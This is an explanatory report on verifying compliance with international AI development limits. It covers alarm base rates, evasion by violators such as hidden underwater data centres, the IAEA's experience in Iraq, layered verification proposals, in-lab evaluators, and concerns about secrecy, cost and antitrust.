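Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose two of the 200 companies subject to a limit are breaking it, and a test based on public signals catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of compliant companies. On average, the test flags 1.6 of the two violators and 19.8 of the 198 compliant companies, so fewer than two of about 21 alarms are real.

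A second signal with the same error rates helps a great deal if it is independent of the first:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violators flagged | Compliant companies flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.6 | 19.8 | 7% |
| Two signals, and both must flag the company | 1.3 | 2.0 | 39% |
| Three signals, and all must flag the company | 1.0 | 0.2 | 84% |
| Two signals, and either is enough | 1.9 | 37.6 | 5% |

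However, requiring both signals raises the chance of missing a violator from 20% to 36%, and requiring all three raises it to 49%. Inspectors who have time to investigate 21 companies may do better to filter with one public signal and then use a more reliable method, such as a site visit.

A second signal's independence from the first matters as much as its accuracy. If the second signal also flags half of the compliant companies that the first one flagged, about ten false alarms remain, and only 11% of the remaining alarms are real. Chip sales estimates and company accounts can share errors in this way, but satellite images and an employee's report are much less likely to.

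The result also depends on how many companies the regime covers. If it applied to only five leading developers and one broke the limits, the single test would flag 0.8 violators and 0.4 compliant companies on average, so two-thirds of the alarms would be real.

### When companies know they are watched

Analysts learn what a public signal means by observing companies that are not trying to hide their research. Once a limit is in force, violators have a reason to change their behaviour, while compliant companies mostly do not. The signal therefore detects fewer violators but produces the same number of false alarms. If the share of breaches it detects falls from 80% to 40%, the share of alarms that are real falls from about one in 13 to about one in 26. Data from before the limit will not show this change, because they describe companies that had nothing to conceal.

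Some signals are harder to suppress than others. A company can easily stop publishing papers or advertising jobs, but a large data centre always needs electricity and gives off heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme way of hiding one, which is to build it under the sea. It concludes that a training run there on 100,000 H100e is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because the machines now need so much hands-on maintenance. Underground sites are easier to maintain than underwater ones and easier to hide during construction, since a builder could disguise the digging as mining, but they may be easier to detect once finished.

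A signal that a determined violator can avoid may still be useful, because avoiding it takes money, time and people. Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so a violator would have to hire one of them, and its staff might reveal the project.

Inspectors also have to decide how much to reveal about their methods. Publishing the methods lets other countries check the results, but it also lets violators study how to evade them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods and keeping others secret. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), recommended exercises in which one team tries to evade the inspectors, to find gaps before a real violator does.

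### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The closest precedent comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991 its inspectors mainly checked material that governments had declared. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*, Iraq let them inspect its declared uranium while running a secret weapons programme, partly at the Tuwaitha research centre.

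Iraq's declared uranium was also at risk of diversion. IAEA inspectors made a routine check of the country's highly enriched uranium in November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* recounts that Iraq planned to divert the uranium after the inspectors left and prepare it for a weapon by April 1991, so an inspection six months later would have been too late.

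According to an IAEA account of the first inspections after the Gulf War, the press had speculated for years about secret Iraqi activities, but no hard information was public. National governments held the little that existed and gave the inspectors edited versions.

Inspectors uncovered the programme after the war, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider access. Even then, Iraq denied any work on weapons until October 1991, during the seventh inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Iraq released much more information in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, a general who had overseen its weapons programmes, left the country.

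Access also cleared up a false alarm. According to a United Nations document, the tenth inspection team searched a site where the UN suspected there was an underground reactor for making plutonium. The team found no such facility and no documents suggesting that one existed.

### How the Additional Protocol combined open sources with access

On May 15, 1997, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which widened its powers. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., 2010) begins its history in 1991, so the reform took about six years. A country that accepts the protocol must report more of its activities, including some nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. It must also let inspectors visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there.

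The IAEA also systematically collects and analyses scientific literature, as Scher notes. If a country's scientists publish work on a process that their government hasn't reported, the agency can ask for an explanation and then request a visit, even if the publication doesn't prove a breach. In the example of the 200 companies, open sources would produce the 21 alarms, and access to the companies would show which two were real.

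Access also has limits. The protocol binds only countries that choose to accept it, and governments may hesitate to use the rights they have. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections at any site in a member country, with no right of refusal, but Scher points out that no member has ever requested one.

Limits on AI research are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons in several ways. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on a wall long afterwards, but a training run leaves no such trace. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for a bomb, whereas the same chips can train a banned model or answer customers' questions. Some important AI research also needs only a single server, while a bomb takes kilograms of material that few countries can make.

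Secrets are also harder to protect in AI inspections, because an inspector who examines a company's code could steal its most valuable asset, while one who weighs uranium learns little worth stealing. AI is easier to control in one respect, because fewer companies can make advanced chips than can mine uranium. This helps in controlling future chips, but not the millions already sold.

### Six layers of verification

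Proposals for AI agreements give public evidence a supporting role. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI computing. Each could in principle cover all the tasks on its own, so one can catch what another misses.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not be able to trust the chips or their makers |
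| Taps on the network | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors on the chips | Meters record power use, and a trusted computer reruns parts of the declared work | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches safely and may earn rewards | Few people may know, and those few may be loyal |
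| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence without the other side's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

The last three need little new technology and could start soonest. It will probably be possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

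Baker and colleagues class satellite images, open sources, suppliers' information and financial audits as supplements, because a violator could get around each of them. Under their plan for ambiguous findings, inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks, and only later require a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties. Public evidence fits best into the first steps, since a suspicious job posting, for example, could justify a question but not a shutdown.

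In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that governments' ability to reach agreements may depend on being able to check each other's compliance. They analyse several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, so that their conclusions don't depend on goodwill.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals. Six include satellite surveillance, but only two include financial intelligence and only two include monitoring where researchers work. Overall, the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones.

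### Evaluators inside laboratories

In 2026 the debate turned to checks inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to providing this access.

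Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new leading model or start using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Evaluators would work inside every leading developer. The fourth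 principle would limit how quickly companies use stronger models to build the next ones, perhaps through a waiting period, and the fifth would moderate the pace of progress across the industry. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may do research on improving future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. Outsiders could hardly check either step. The company's chips would probably do other work in the meantime, so its power use and cloud bill would look much the same.

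The evaluators could still use public signals to check whether a company has shown them all its computers, by comparing its list with leases, permits and suppliers' filings. Public signals matter more for companies that admit no evaluators, including foreign companies. Amodei relies on export controls and strong security to keep Chinese developers from overtaking American companies while the American companies slow down. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that better verification tools would let both countries slow down without trusting each other.

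Critics object to the plan's source as well as its content. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei also says self-regulation is not enough, because one defecting company could put the public at risk. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

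### Secrecy, cost and antitrust

Companies and governments fear that inspectors will leak or steal secrets. For example, METR's report on Anthropic was redacted because of this concern, although METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, replies that new tools could make compliance credible without exposing secrets. For example, both sides could build a sealed computer that tests a company's model and releases only "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues warn that attackers could probably hack the current versions of the chip features that would protect such data. They also point out that a list of a company's data centres is much less sensitive than its code, and public evidence can help to check that list.

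The second objection is cost. Precise monitoring could require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip in a data centre, which means making and installing millions of devices. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Staff are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would have to test leading models before release. If CAISI missed the deadline, a developer could release its model without the test, so the rule would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to test models on time.

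This is easier to solve because there are few leading developers. The institute counts roughly five and thinks government testing could be faster than building a private testing industry from scratch. Scher notes a precedent for full-time inspectors, whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Antitrust law poses a different problem. It generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise to slow research could look like such an agreement. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Legislation is one solution, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other.

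If companies showed each other their chip counts and training schedules as evidence of compliance, they could use that information to coordinate prices or product launches. A regulator could instead collect the figures and publish only whether each company had complied. Independent researchers who work from public records avoid the problem, because their estimates don't require competitors to exchange information.
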